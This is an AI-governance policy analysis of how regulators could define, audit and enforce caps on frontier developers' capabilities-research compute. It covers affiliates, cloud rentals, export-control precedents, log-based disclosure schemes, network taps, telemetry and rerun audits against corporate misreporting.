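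Epoch AI estimates how many chips each developer uses, including the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent. For a laboratory inside a larger company, such as Google DeepMind, it counts the chips that the parent allocates to the laboratory but not those that the parent rents to others. A developer decides what runs on the chips counted, so it can report their use from its own records. But the total leaves out work that an outside firm does for the developer on the firm's own chips.

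Counting the compute behind all results a developer receives would include that work. This total is the closest to what a budget is meant to limit, because research improves a developer's models equally no matter who owned the chips. It is also the hardest to measure, because a developer that buys a dataset may not know how much compute went into it.

The table gives the company that would have to report the work under each boundary.

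| Arrangement | Chips owned | Chips used | Results received |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sister company does research for the developer on its own chips | Sister company | Sister company | Developer |
| A cloud company runs the developer's model for customers | Cloud company | Whichever company controls the chips | Nobody, unless the answers go into research |
| A partner has rights to research that the developer does on rented chips | Cloud company | Developer | Developer and partner |
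| The developer rents a rival's chips for research | Rival | Developer | Developer |
| The developer rents a start-up's spare servers for research | The servers' owner | Developer | Developer |
| The developer does research with a rival's model | The chips' owner | Rival, as customer serving | Developer |

All companies have to use the same rule for which chips they report. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which Epoch AI puts at about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 would be counted twice if SpaceX reported the chips it owns and Anthropic reported the chips it uses, and left out if SpaceX reported the chips it uses and Anthropic reported the chips it owns.

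### Laboratories inside larger companies

If a cap is a percentage, the boundary also determines the total to which the percentage applies. By Epoch AI's central estimates, Google owned 4.98 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about 3.42 million were installed and running and 1.58 million were used by Google DeepMind. A 5% cap would allow research on 249,000 H100-equivalents if it applied to everything Google owned, 171,000 if it applied to the chips in operation, and 79,000 if it applied to DeepMind's share. Epoch AI is unsure of that share, which could be from a third to two-thirds of the chips in operation. Even so, the choice of boundary could easily double or triple the research allowed.

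Meta's serving share raises a similar problem. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, uses slightly more than half of the company's operating chips. Meta uses the rest mainly to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks. If that work counted as customer serving, Meta would be more than two-thirds of the way to a 70% floor before any customer used one of the laboratory's models.

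A regulator could avoid this by counting research anywhere in the corporate group but calculating the percentage only from the chips used for advanced AI. Separating those chips from the rest would be imprecise, since Epoch AI is not sure how much of DeepMind's work supports Google's older businesses. A cap in chip-hours would not require this separation, but the regulator would have to revise it as fleets grew.

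The research total should cover the whole corporate group because sister companies can work on the same model. In 2026, SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool. Cursor now develops models with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI laboratory, and Epoch AI will probably combine their compute in future estimates. A budget that named only SpaceXAI would leave out any research Cursor ran for their shared models.

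### Cloud partners

When a cloud company sells a developer's model from its own servers, the work is customer serving, so the main risk is that the developer counts serving it does not control as its own. Epoch AI's high estimate puts Microsoft's servers for OpenAI's models at 25% of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. If a developer with a million chips could add 250,000 such chips to its total, a 5% cap on research would allow it to use 62,500 chips instead of 50,000. The developer could also meet a 70% serving floor with 625,000 of its own chips instead of 700,000.

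The cloud company might also count the same 250,000 chips toward its own floor. Who pays whom does not settle which company should count them. Anthropic pays for the chips that cloud companies use to sell Claude, while OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from Microsoft's sales since they renegotiated their agreement in April 2026. A simpler rule would assign the chip-hours to whichever company can decide what else the chips are used for. If the cloud company decides, the developer would exclude those chip-hours from both its customer-service compute and its total compute.

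Some partners also have rights to a developer's research, as Microsoft has had under its agreements with OpenAI. If a developer and its partner each have a million chips and a 5% cap, and the partner may use everything the developer discovers, the partner can benefit from research on 100,000 chips while reporting only 50,000. A strict results-received rule would use up the partner's whole allowance before it ran any experiments, even if it never looked at the developer's work. It would be fairer to count research when the partner receives a model, dataset or method, rather than when it gains the right to one.

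### Rivals and spare servers

Developers that compete for customers also rent chips to each other. Besides its agreement with Anthropic, SpaceX has agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October 2026 for $920 million a month. Meta also considered supplying Anthropic but decided against it for now, according to the Hindustan Times.

These leases would undermine a serving floor that treated anyone who rents chips as a customer. Two developers with a million chips each could rent 700,000 to each other and use all the rented chips for research. Both would report that 70% of their chips served outside customers. Epoch AI's method prevents this by counting rented chips in the tenant's total instead of the owner's.

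The budget also has to cover companies that rent chips from others. SpaceX rents chips to Reflection AI, a start-up that develops models, for $150 million a month. If Reflection pays the same price per chip as Google does, it gets the equivalent of about 46,000 H100s. That is nearly as many as a developer with a million chips could use for capabilities research under a 5% cap. If a budget applied only to the largest developers, a start-up of this size could do almost as much research as they could.

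A developer can also pay to use a rival's model for research, for example by having the rival's programming agent write training software. The rival correctly records this as serving a customer, and the developer's own chips aren't used, so a total based on whose chips did the work counts it as customer service. It counts as the developer's research only if compute is assigned to whoever receives the results. The amount of compute could become large if a competitor had the best research agent, although the competitor might refuse to sell it for that purpose.

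Reselling spare servers adds another company to the chain. The Hindustan Times reports that some start-ups expected demand that never came and had to resell their spare computing capacity. Brokers describe a similar surplus in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. If a start-up rents servers from a cloud company and passes them on to a developer, the cloud company's bill names the start-up, and only the start-up knows who the developer is. Every company that passes on capacity would therefore have to report who received it.

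### How export controls dealt with subsidiaries

US export controls have faced the same problem with Chinese companies. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the company is elsewhere. The US government confirmed this in May 2026 guidance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

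A company that could not buy AI chips could still rent time on them or pay to use a model that ran on them. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military. The sales were apparently legal, because export law did not restrict subsidiaries' access to AI services. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute abroad, including a third of their compute suitable for training the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100s.

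The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies the ultimate-parent test to rented computing power as well. The US Commerce Department released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that will provide "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power" to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

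The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. This equals 758 H100s, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In the same document, the Commerce Department states that its 2023 rule also applies when a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's compute. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia told data centre operators in November to get 51% of their business from companies outside China. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a limit of half the compute would allow a Chinese company to use up to 50,000, about 66 times the new threshold. A compute budget should likewise not exempt a supplier merely because the developer is a small part of its business.

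### What the rule closes

Under the ultimate-parent test, a restricted company can no longer avoid the control by renting through a Singapore subsidiary. Data centres must also find out whether restricted companies directly or indirectly own or control their customers. The National Law Review notes that the government wrote this requirement with corporate restructurings and spin-offs in mind.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply when a data centre serves a permitted customer that trains or provides models for a restricted one. The restricted company never uses the chips itself, so the rule depends partly on who receives the results. A compute budget could likewise cover a contractor that trains models for a developer.

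The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. If a data centre later starts to provide restricted access, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if another company imported the chips. This is a sensible precedent for chips that can change use within minutes, because approval given at sale would soon be out of date. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that linked data centres count together if they share work as a single system, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several connected sites.

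### What it leaves open

The rule's largest gap is that Chinese companies can still rent chips in American data centres, because the rule controls exports and those chips have not been exported. ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this. As it stands, the rule would not have stopped the sales to the Singapore subsidiaries if the models ran on American servers.

The rule also exempts chips used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. DayOne operates the two largest data centres in ChinaTalk's account of Chinese-linked sites in Johor, Malaysia, and gets 69% of its revenue from one company. ChinaTalk thinks that company is ByteDance, which runs recommender systems but also trains AI models. Applying the exemption therefore requires checking what the chips are used for, and a compute auditor would have the same difficulty telling customer service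 from research.

Data centres that are not linked each have their own threshold. A customer that rented a little from many operators could have a large total that none of them knew about. This is a reason for a compute budget to add up chip-hours by customer instead of by data centre.

Operators may also lack the information the rule requires. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not let them ask who their customers' customers are. WilmerHale questions whether the government has legal authority for all parts of the rule. The Commerce Department used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls. The department supported a bill that would extend its powers to remote access, but Congress has not passed it.

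### Enforcement so far

Foreign data centres that already served restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. ChinaTalk reports that the government expects about a hundred more licence applications a year and has not said what it will consider when deciding them. The government has apparently not yet penalised anyone under the new rule.

There is some evidence of enforcement from before it took effect. The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, which reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In early November, after US officials objected, Oracle dropped a deal that would reportedly have let Tencent use 100,000 chips for five years. But the Megaspeed case suggests that a large intermediary can operate for some time before investigators act.

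Partial enforcement would still have some effect. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional tenth of China's rented compute that the rule blocks will, by the end of 2028, have delayed growth in Chinese companies' most useful compute by slightly over a month. ChinaTalk treats its figures as illustrative, and they measure compute rather than the quality of AI models.

Affiliate rules can also be suspended for reasons unrelated to how well they work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended another rule, which applied restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, for a year. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless the government extended it. A budget that depended on an affiliate test would lose much of its coverage during such a suspension, and the developer would keep any research its affiliates finished in that time.

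### A control test for affiliates

The simplest remedy for affiliates is to treat them as part of the developer. The budget would cover every company the developer controls, the company that controls it, and any others under the same control. All their research would go into one total, and work they did for each other would never count as serving customers.

Majority ownership is easy to verify, but one company can also control another through voting rights, board seats or a contract that makes it the other's only customer. A test based on any shareholding would be too broad. Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic, so it could combine three competitors into one group and make each responsible for research it cannot direct.

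A control test also cannot cover a truly independent company. If a team left a developer, raised its own money and sold its findings back to the developer, the two companies would have no common owner. The Atlantic Council describes founders and staff of spyware companies who reappear at new firms, and recommends monitoring people as well as corporate names. Tracking people might help an auditor decide which suppliers to examine, but it would be unfair as the only test, because researchers often leave to start businesses that have no further ties to their former employer.

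### Counting research by who receives it

The budget could count an independent supplier's chip-hours against whoever receives the results. A firm that sold a developer a million solved programming problems would have to report the compute it used to produce them, and the developer would add that amount to its research total.

The figure has to include the attempts that the supplier threw away. If the supplier kept one solution in ten, an estimate based only on the delivered text would leave out most of the work. When a supplier could not give a figure, the auditor could assume a high one, which would give developers a reason to prefer suppliers that keep good records.

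Suppose ten developers buy the same study from a supplier that used 100 million chip-hours to produce it. If each developer counted only a tenth of those hours against its cap, it would benefit from 100 million chip-hours of research while using 10 million of its allowance. Developers could then pool their research and progress much faster than their caps suggest. Each buyer should therefore count the full 100 million, but a national total should include them only once. Research that the supplier publishes for everyone at the same time could be exempt, since otherwise every developer would have to count every paper its staff read.

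This remedy works only if the buyer is honest or the supplier knows who its customer is. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic told a US Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude and train on its output. If the accusation is correct, Anthropic supplied the compute that produced this training data without knowing who was receiving the data, so a report of its customers at the time would have listed the false names.

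### Matching the developer's report with its suppliers' reports

Rented chips are easier to check than a developer's own chips because two companies have records of them. An auditor can ask each supplier how many chip-hours it provided to the developer and compare the answers with the developer's declaration.

The table gives an invented example for a developer that declares an average of a million chips over 90 days, all of them rented. The figures are in millions of chip-hours.

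| Supplier | Customer named on the bill | Developer's report | Supplier's report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company A | Developer | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Cloud company A | Developer's affiliate | 0 | 54 | 54 |
| Cloud company B | Developer | 600 | 612 | 12 |
| Rival developer | Developer | 360 | 360 | 0 |
| Start-up with spare servers | Developer | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | | 2,160 | 2,256 | 96 |

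The difference of 96 million chip-hours is only about 4% of the declared total, but it is nearly as large as the 108 million that a 5% research cap on that total allows. If the developer had openly used its whole allowance, and the missing hours were also capabilities research, that research would come to 204 million chip-hours, or 9% of the corrected total.

The figures can differ even when no compute has been diverted. Cloud company B may have billed for hours when its servers were down, or converted its chips to H100-equivalents differently. Both sides would have to use the same conversion and the same definition of an hour in use, because a 2% disagreement with one supplier already amounts to a ninth of the research allowance.

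The auditor would find the affiliate's 54 million only if cloud company A's records named the affiliate's parent. A comparison by customer name would leave a difference of just 42 million. There are precedents for collecting this information. A US rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 requires certain buyers of chips in China to screen remote users. Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* says that exporters must also list intended remote users in several countries, including users whose ultimate parent is based there.

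The start-up's chip-hours could appear twice. If it rented its servers from cloud company A, that company would report the same 30 million hours under the start-up's name. The start-up should therefore subtract the capacity it passes on when it reports its own use, and the auditor should assign those hours to the developer alone.

A cloud company might help a developer hide its chip use, particularly if it had invested in the developer. The cloud company would then also have to leave the matching payments out of its report or explain them as something else, which would make the deception harder to keep out of its financial accounts. Barter would be harder to trace, because a developer that exchanged access to its models for chips might leave no payment to compare.

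Matching also doesn't show what the chips were used for. In the example, all 96 million chip-hours might have gone to customers. Matching doesn't cover a supplier that uses its own chips and sells only the finished data, so the auditor would still need the developer's purchase records and the supplier's account of its compute.

### Research outside the agreement

Some research would take place in countries or companies that the budget does not cover. Under a control test, work done by a developer's foreign subsidiary counts toward the developer's total. If an independent foreign laboratory does the work and sends the developer the results, the developer must count them as research received. The regulator may have no power to inspect the laboratory, but it can inspect the developer's contracts, payments and incoming data.

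Neither remedy applies if the foreign laboratory keeps the results and competes with the developer. The research then goes ahead without anyone breaking the budget. Experience in the spyware industry suggests that some companies would move abroad to avoid a budget. The Atlantic Council's study of the market from 1992 to 2024 found that spyware vendors set up subsidiaries in other countries to avoid restrictions at home. QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, used one to reach European customers when export controls limited its sales.

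Chips give a regulator some influence abroad. The November rule applies to foreign data centres because their chips depend on US technology. The government could use similar conditions to make these data centres report their largest AI customers, even in countries that had not joined an agreement. This would be less effective where companies could get enough chips made without US technology, and other governments might object to the reports.

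Where checks on customers are unreliable, the United States also controls chips by destination. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers send monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates. A compute budget could similarly count all of a developer's use in places where checks are unreliable as research, unless the developer proved otherwise.

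Research could also move to domestic companies that the cap does not cover. A tight cap would leave the large developers with chips they could not use for research, and if customers did not want all that capacity, cloud companies might rent some of it to smaller laboratories. Research across the industry would then fall by less than the large developers reported. The research would probably still become less productive, because the smaller laboratories would lack the leading developers' unreleased models and might repeat one another's experiments. A regulator could limit the shift by covering any company that uses more than a fixed number of chips for AI research, counting affiliates as one company.

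## A reporting scheme that covers all the routes

No single record can expose every form of diversion, so Larsen and Dean combine several in a scheme they call "verified compute allocation disclosures". The developer logs all its computing work, sorts it into categories and regularly publishes the totals. An independent auditor then checks the totals.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says an auditor has to verify that the developer splits its visible compute as it claims and that it uses no hidden compute. False labels would defeat the first check, and unlisted chips the second. Lifland thinks nearly every pacing proposal depends on both checks, including proposals that don't mention compute. To verify a waiting period like Anthropic's 14 days, for example, an auditor would have to be sure that the developer was not using the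 new model for capabilities research on any chip, listed or unlisted.

### The log

Each entry in the log gives the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. The other fields depend on the type of work.

| Type of work | User | Details | Links to other entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | The agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started |
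| Customer serving | Customer's API key or login | Model, tokens, transcript unless the contract forbids it, and whether the exchange feeds into training | None |
| Internal inference | Internal API key | Model, tokens, and transcript unless zero retention applies | AI research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the monitor | Model, tokens, and transcript unless zero retention applies | The work that it monitors |

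The entries vary widely in size. In Larsen and Dean's sample log, one training job takes 96,000 chip-hours, while one customer's session takes less than half a chip-hour. An auditor who picked entries at random would pick almost only small requests, so picking them in proportion to their chip-hours would work better.

The links let an auditor follow a piece of research from one entry to the next. If an internal agent designs an experiment and starts it, the log has one entry for the agent's use of the model and another for the experiment, and each links to the other. An auditor who found only the experiment's entry could then add the agent's chip-hours to the experiment's total.

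Monitoring also provides a second count of customer use. In the sample log, a program that checks for misuse processes 41 million tokens, the same number as one of the customer entries. If the developer claimed many more customer tokens than its monitors had read, the auditor could investigate the discrepancy. This check is only partly independent, because the developer also runs the monitors.

### Sorting the jobs

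The developer next uses AI classifiers and people to sort the logged jobs into capabilities research and other work. Larsen and Dean count anything that improves capabilities as capabilities research, but admit they cannot define this sharply. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as the internal work outside it cannot improve capabilities much.

That condition becomes harder to meet as the cap tightens, because the developer has a stronger reason to misclassify capabilities research and more room to do it. In their example without a cap, capabilities research takes 66% of compute, while misuse monitors, other research and idle chips take 15%. In the example with a 20% cap, those three categories take 29%, because the developer runs more monitors and more safety research. If a tenth of that 29% were really capabilities research, the developer would be using about 23% of its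 compute for capabilities research instead of the permitted 20%.

Chan and colleagues propose a similar breakdown for a different purpose, as one of 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and how that affects progress and oversight. The metric would split a developer's compute into pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and use by outside customers. If internal inference grew relative to customer use, AI systems might be doing more of the research.

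They rate the feasibility of this metric as moderate to high. Developers probably track their compute closely, both to control costs and because a large pre-training run needs months of planning and reserved hardware. The main difficulty is sorting compute by use. One classifier could label the jobs that staff submit to a cluster, and another could label the records of internal agents and chats, but developers would still have to build this system.

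This rating is more encouraging for the log than for a cap. Chan and colleagues divide compute by stage of work, so their figure for internal inference would include research agents, safety tests and office use. A developer could report that figure accurately without revealing whether it had kept to a research cap. Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments could collect the figures confidentially and combine them into an industry total. Governments could use that total to follow a trend, but not to enforce limits on individual developers, because it would not show one developer's excess.

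They also warn that companies would collect most of the metrics themselves and might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A research cap would give companies a more direct reason to do so. The United Nations is more optimistic and lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. This seems right for the amount, but how easily inspectors could verify the allocation depends on the categories. The split between training and inference is much easier to verify than the split between research and customer inference.

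### Idle chips

After sorting the jobs, the developer estimates how much compute was idle. Neither an idle chip nor a chip running an unlogged job leaves an entry in the log. A developer with a million chips has 336 million chip-hours in two weeks. If its log accounts for 312 million, the auditor cannot tell from the log alone whether the other 24 million were idle or spent on unlogged jobs.

### What the developer publishes

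Larsen and Dean suggest, for example, a public report every two weeks that gives the division of compute, the methods behind it and the ratios for converting between chip types. The ratios matter because a developer could lower its reported research compute without moving any work, by giving too little weight to the chips it uses for research.

The report would also include an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Financial auditors usually give an opinion on whether a company's accounts are materially correct, but a numerical estimate of the error is more useful here because readers need to know whether the research might have exceeded the cap.

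Finally, the developer would describe perhaps 30 of its non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute in this category were really used for capabilities research, the chance of the sample missing it would be 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%. That is a low chance for such a small sample, but the 70/25/5 proposal needs a more sensitive check. It reserves 25% of compute for safety research, and a tenth of that is 2.5% of all compute, or half of what the 5% cap allows for capabilities.

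Smaller amounts of mislabelling are easier to miss. If 2% of the safety share were mislabelled, capabilities research would exceed the cap by a tenth, and a sample of 30 projects would miss it more than half the time. Six reports, each with a fresh sample, would reduce the chance of missing it to less than 3%. These figures assume that readers would recognise capabilities research from the developer's own description. The sample also leaves out customer accounts, so it cannot expose research that the developer has recorded as customer use.

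Larsen and Dean want the report to carry legal consequences. They would first include it in the safety framework that SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, requires from large developers. Later they would move it to financial disclosures or to a regulation with real penalties. They expect a chief executive and board who might be liable for false figures to have the company check the figures thoroughly.

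Executives could still lie, and staff could conspire without their knowledge. Research could also move into convenient categories without anyone deciding to deceive. Larsen and Dean consider this a particular risk with outside compute and project classification, so they would have the company state explicitly that it does not move research in either of these ways. An omission that someone might otherwise have excused as a matter of interpretation would then make the statement false.

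### Why the basic scheme is not enough

Larsen and Dean do not think the steps so far are robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would put the system under much more pressure. A developer that only has to publish its compute use gains little from a false figure beyond better publicity. Under a cap, though, each chip-hour of research that it reports under another category lets it do one more.

Their diagram places five of the seven possible attacks on the scheme where work enters the log, and the other two (outside compute and misclassification) between the log and the public report. If that is right, better classifiers would solve the smaller part of the problem, because a classifier cannot correct a false number of chip-hours or find a job that the log leaves out.

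Larsen and Dean estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if developers had strong reasons to cheat. The figure does not come from a trial.

### What an error of 6% would allow

Larsen and Dean summarise this estimate without saying what the 6% is a share of, and the two most natural readings lead to very different conclusions. A 5% cap allows the developer with a million chips 16.8 million chip-hours of capabilities research in two weeks. An error of 6% of all its compute would be 20.2 million chip-hours, which is more than the cap, while 6% of its capabilities research compute would be 1.0 million, equivalent to 3,000 chips running for the full two weeks.

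The table shows the most research a developer could do while reporting exactly the amount allowed. The figures are in millions of chip-hours over two weeks, with the share of all compute in brackets.

| Research cap | Reported research | Actual research if the error is 6% of all compute | Actual research if the error is 6% of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.8 | 37.0 (11%) | 17.8 (5.3%) |
| 15% | 50.4 | 70.6 (21%) | 53.4 (15.9%) |
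| 20% | 67.2 | 87.4 (26%) | 71.2 (21.2%) |

The error seems more likely to mean 6% of all compute, because hidden research could be anywhere in the developer's fleet, so the auditor's uncertainty should depend on the size of the fleet rather than on the cap. An error that large would also be tolerable in Larsen and Dean's example. If a developer with a 20% cap really used 26% of its compute for research, that share would still be less than half the original 66%.

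Under the 70/25/5 proposal, customers receive about 235 million chip-hours in two weeks. To limit the error to 6% of the research, the auditor would have to know that amount to within 0.4%, even if every other category were correct.

If the error is 6% of all compute, the scheme could roughly enforce the caps that Larsen and Dean discuss. A regulator could allow for the error by setting the official limit 6 percentage points below the share it wants, so to keep actual research below 20%, it would set the limit at 14%. The scheme could not enforce a 5% cap, because the limit would have to be below zero.

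Publishing more reports would not solve this. Honest mistakes would partly cancel out over the 26 reports in a year, because some figures would be too high and others too low. But a developer deliberately hiding research would skew its figures in the same direction every time.

### What each level of detail exposes

A regulator could ask for much less than the full log, or for evidence from sources other than the developer. The table compares five levels of detail, assuming an auditor who receives one level also receives those above it.

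| Level of detail | Routes it exposes | Routes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Company totals | Chip-hours missing from the account, if the auditor knows how many chips the developer owns or rents | Research under another label, and bursts within a reporting period |
| Totals by site | A missing site, or one whose equipment or power use does not fit its declared purpose | Research that shares a site with customer serving |
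| Job logs | Night-time research, bursts, servers lent to training, use of stored data, and training on customer traffic | Research requests to a model that is also serving customers |
| Request metadata | Staff on commercial accounts, access to unreleased models, and accounts with unusual patterns of use | Contractors whose use looks ordinary, and data that customers sell back |
| Independent measurement | False or missing entries in the developer's records | Accurate entries for a nominal customer account, and chips at sites the auditor does not know about |

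Job logs add the most information about timing because they record when each job starts and ends. Totals by site are more useful if a developer keeps research and customer serving in separate data centres than if it mixes them.

For research inference, the important step is giving the auditor request metadata as well as job logs. Suppose the developer runs 16.8 million chip-hours of research through a contractor's account in two weeks, doubling the research it does under a 5% cap. The job log might show only a long-running program that serves customers. The request metadata would show one account using 7% of all customer serving, which would be hard to overlook. If the developer spread the work over 100 accounts, each would use only 0.07%, and the auditor would need the tests of a real customer to identify them.

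Even the full set of records would not cover research run on another company's chips. The auditor would still have to match the developer's report with its suppliers' reports and examine the developer's data purchases.

### Recording network traffic

The developer writes the log, so an auditor needs evidence from another source to check it. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose placing devices called network taps on every wire that carries information between a data centre's computers and the outside world. Each tap computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the data that passes through it.

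The auditor can later choose some of the recorded traffic and ask the developer for the original data. The developer sends it to a protected computer system, which recomputes the hash. If the new hash matches the original, the data is the same as when it was sent. The developer cannot invent a day of customer requests afterwards, because the hashes would not match.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how this could produce a compute report. The protected system analyses the data and releases only a report in a format that the developer and auditor have agreed in advance. The auditor relies on the system to produce an accurate report, and the developer relies on it to reveal nothing else. To avoid trusting each other's digital equipment, they repeat calculations, compare the results and physically monitor the machines. Zero-knowledge proofs, which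 prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, could replace the repeated calculations if they become practical.

With such a record, an auditor could check randomly chosen past moments. If 200,000 chips had switched to research at 3 a.m. last Tuesday, the recorded traffic would contain far too few customer requests to account for those chips' workload.

Zero data retention is an obstacle because the developer can't hand over original data it has deleted. The taps would still hold fingerprints of the deleted prompts, but nobody could turn those back into text. The protected system might analyse a random sample of the data before the developer deleted it, but customers would have to accept that.

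### Measuring the chips

Telemetry is data that equipment collects about its own operation. For a chip, it can include power use, memory use and the amount of data exchanged with other chips. An auditor could use it to check the estimate of idle compute, because a chip doing heavy calculations uses much more power than an idle one.

Telemetry might also expose jobs that a developer has disguised. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, looks for ways to detect developers that split or modify their jobs to avoid regulation, using information that a cloud company could realistically collect. Splitting a job matters less under a research cap than under a rule about single training runs, because the auditor adds all the pieces together. But a developer could still evade the cap by modifying a training job to resemble customer serving, and Seferis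 and Fist's approach would help detect that.

Ordinary telemetry passes through software that the developer may control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes more secure equipment, including the guarantee processors mentioned earlier and their protective enclosures. The equipment could log a chip's work for later auditing and count the operations that many chips performed together. Some designs are for new chips, and others would add hardware to existing ones. Adding hardware would matter for a cap that started soon, because developers already have very large fleets of chips.

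### Repeating part of the work

An auditor can also rerun a random sample of logged jobs. For an inference job, the auditor needs the model, the request, the answer and the settings the developer used. The auditor runs the request through the same model and compares the result with the recorded answer. Chips may round numbers differently or add them in a different order, so the comparison must allow for small differences.

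This would catch a developer that invented customer requests to account for chip-hours it used for research. Under the 70/25/5 proposal, hiding a tenth of the research allowance this way would make about 0.7% of the customer-serving record false. If the auditor could recognise every false entry, a sample of about 420 entries, chosen in proportion to chip-hours, would have a 95% chance of including at least one. A sample of that size seems manageable for a large developer.

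A developer could also exaggerate how long genuine requests took. If it added 7% to the chip-hours of every customer request, it could hide about as much research as a 5% cap allows. The answers would still be correct when the auditor reran the requests, so the auditor would have to compare the times too. This is difficult because a long request can take about four times as much chip time per token as a short one, and the time also depends on what else the chips are processing. The auditor would have to rerun whole groups of requests under realistic conditions.

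All these measurements depend on knowing where the chips are. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an early draft, proposes a verification system that rival countries could add to existing data centres. It acknowledges that inspectors would need a reliable way to track chips, because a government and its domestic companies might build a data centre in secret. The draft sets that problem aside as more political than technical. Tracking may be easier within one country, where the government could require suppliers to report their sales and is less likely to help a developer hide a site.

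The systems for rival countries may also be more elaborate than a domestic regulator needs. A regulator that can enter a data centre, question staff and punish false statements does not have to prove everything through hardware. But it would still need some independent measurement, because a developer could give an inspector a log that was consistent but false.

### Why detecting training is not enough

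Many verification methods aim to distinguish training from inference. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) examines one that relies on large training runs needing much faster connections between chips than serving customers does. An inspector would limit the bandwidth of a data centre's internal network to prevent large-scale training. The developer could then credibly claim that the chips were, for instance, serving customers and not training new models.

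But such a limit would hardly affect research inference, because an internal research agent needs no more bandwidth than a customer's agent. More accurate telemetry would not help either, because the chips do the same calculations for both.

An auditor can therefore measure the division between training and inference correctly and still miss a large breach. Suppose the auditor establishes that a developer used 20% of its compute for training and 80% for inference. The measurements would be the same whether the developer used all of that 80% for customers, or 50% for customers and 30% for research agents.

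Lifland gives another reason not to limit training alone. A developer that delays its training runs but continues other research accumulates unused improvements. China or others could steal these before training resumes. When it does resume, the developer can apply them all at once, so progress may suddenly accelerate. A research cap is meant to prevent this accumulation, but it can do so only if it also covers research inference.

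Rollouts are a partial exception, because they may leave a trace that customer serving does not. The model that serves customers may stay the same for weeks, while rollouts for a model in training need its newest parameters after each update. If the training happens in another data centre, network taps at the boundary would record new parameters arriving repeatedly. If training and rollouts share a data centre, the parameters never cross the boundary, and the auditor would need taps inside it. Agents that use a released model need no new parameters, so this method would miss them.

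Network recordings might still help the auditor trace some of the answers. Lifland points out that auditors would have to check whether models sold to outside users were doing research that later returned to the developer. If the protected system had access to the developer's traffic, it could compare the answers sent to customers with the data arriving at research sites. A close match would be strong evidence that a customer had sold the developer's output back to it. A supplier that paraphrased the answers, or sent only the conclusions of an experiment, would be much harder to find this way.

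## What finer reporting costs, and the alternatives

An auditor who receives job logs, request metadata and independent measurements can find diversions that don't show up in company totals. Each extra level of detail costs more to produce and reveals more about the developer and its customers. The expense looks small compared with what a leading developer spends on chips. Lost privacy, exposed trade secrets and legal risk may be harder to accept, and they are the main reasons to consider simpler rules.

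### What developers already record

Developers already record much of the necessary information, because they need token counts to bill customers and schedules to assign chips to jobs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's allocation, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

Financial auditors check some of these records too. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, describe the financial figures in Anthropic's filing as largely audited. But as of early November, when they wrote, Anthropic had not disclosed how much it paid each of its main cloud suppliers or filed the supplier contracts. A compute auditor would need both the payment figures and the contracts to match the developer's chip-hours with its suppliers' records.

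| Subject | What the developer probably has | What a compute budget would add |
|---|---|---|
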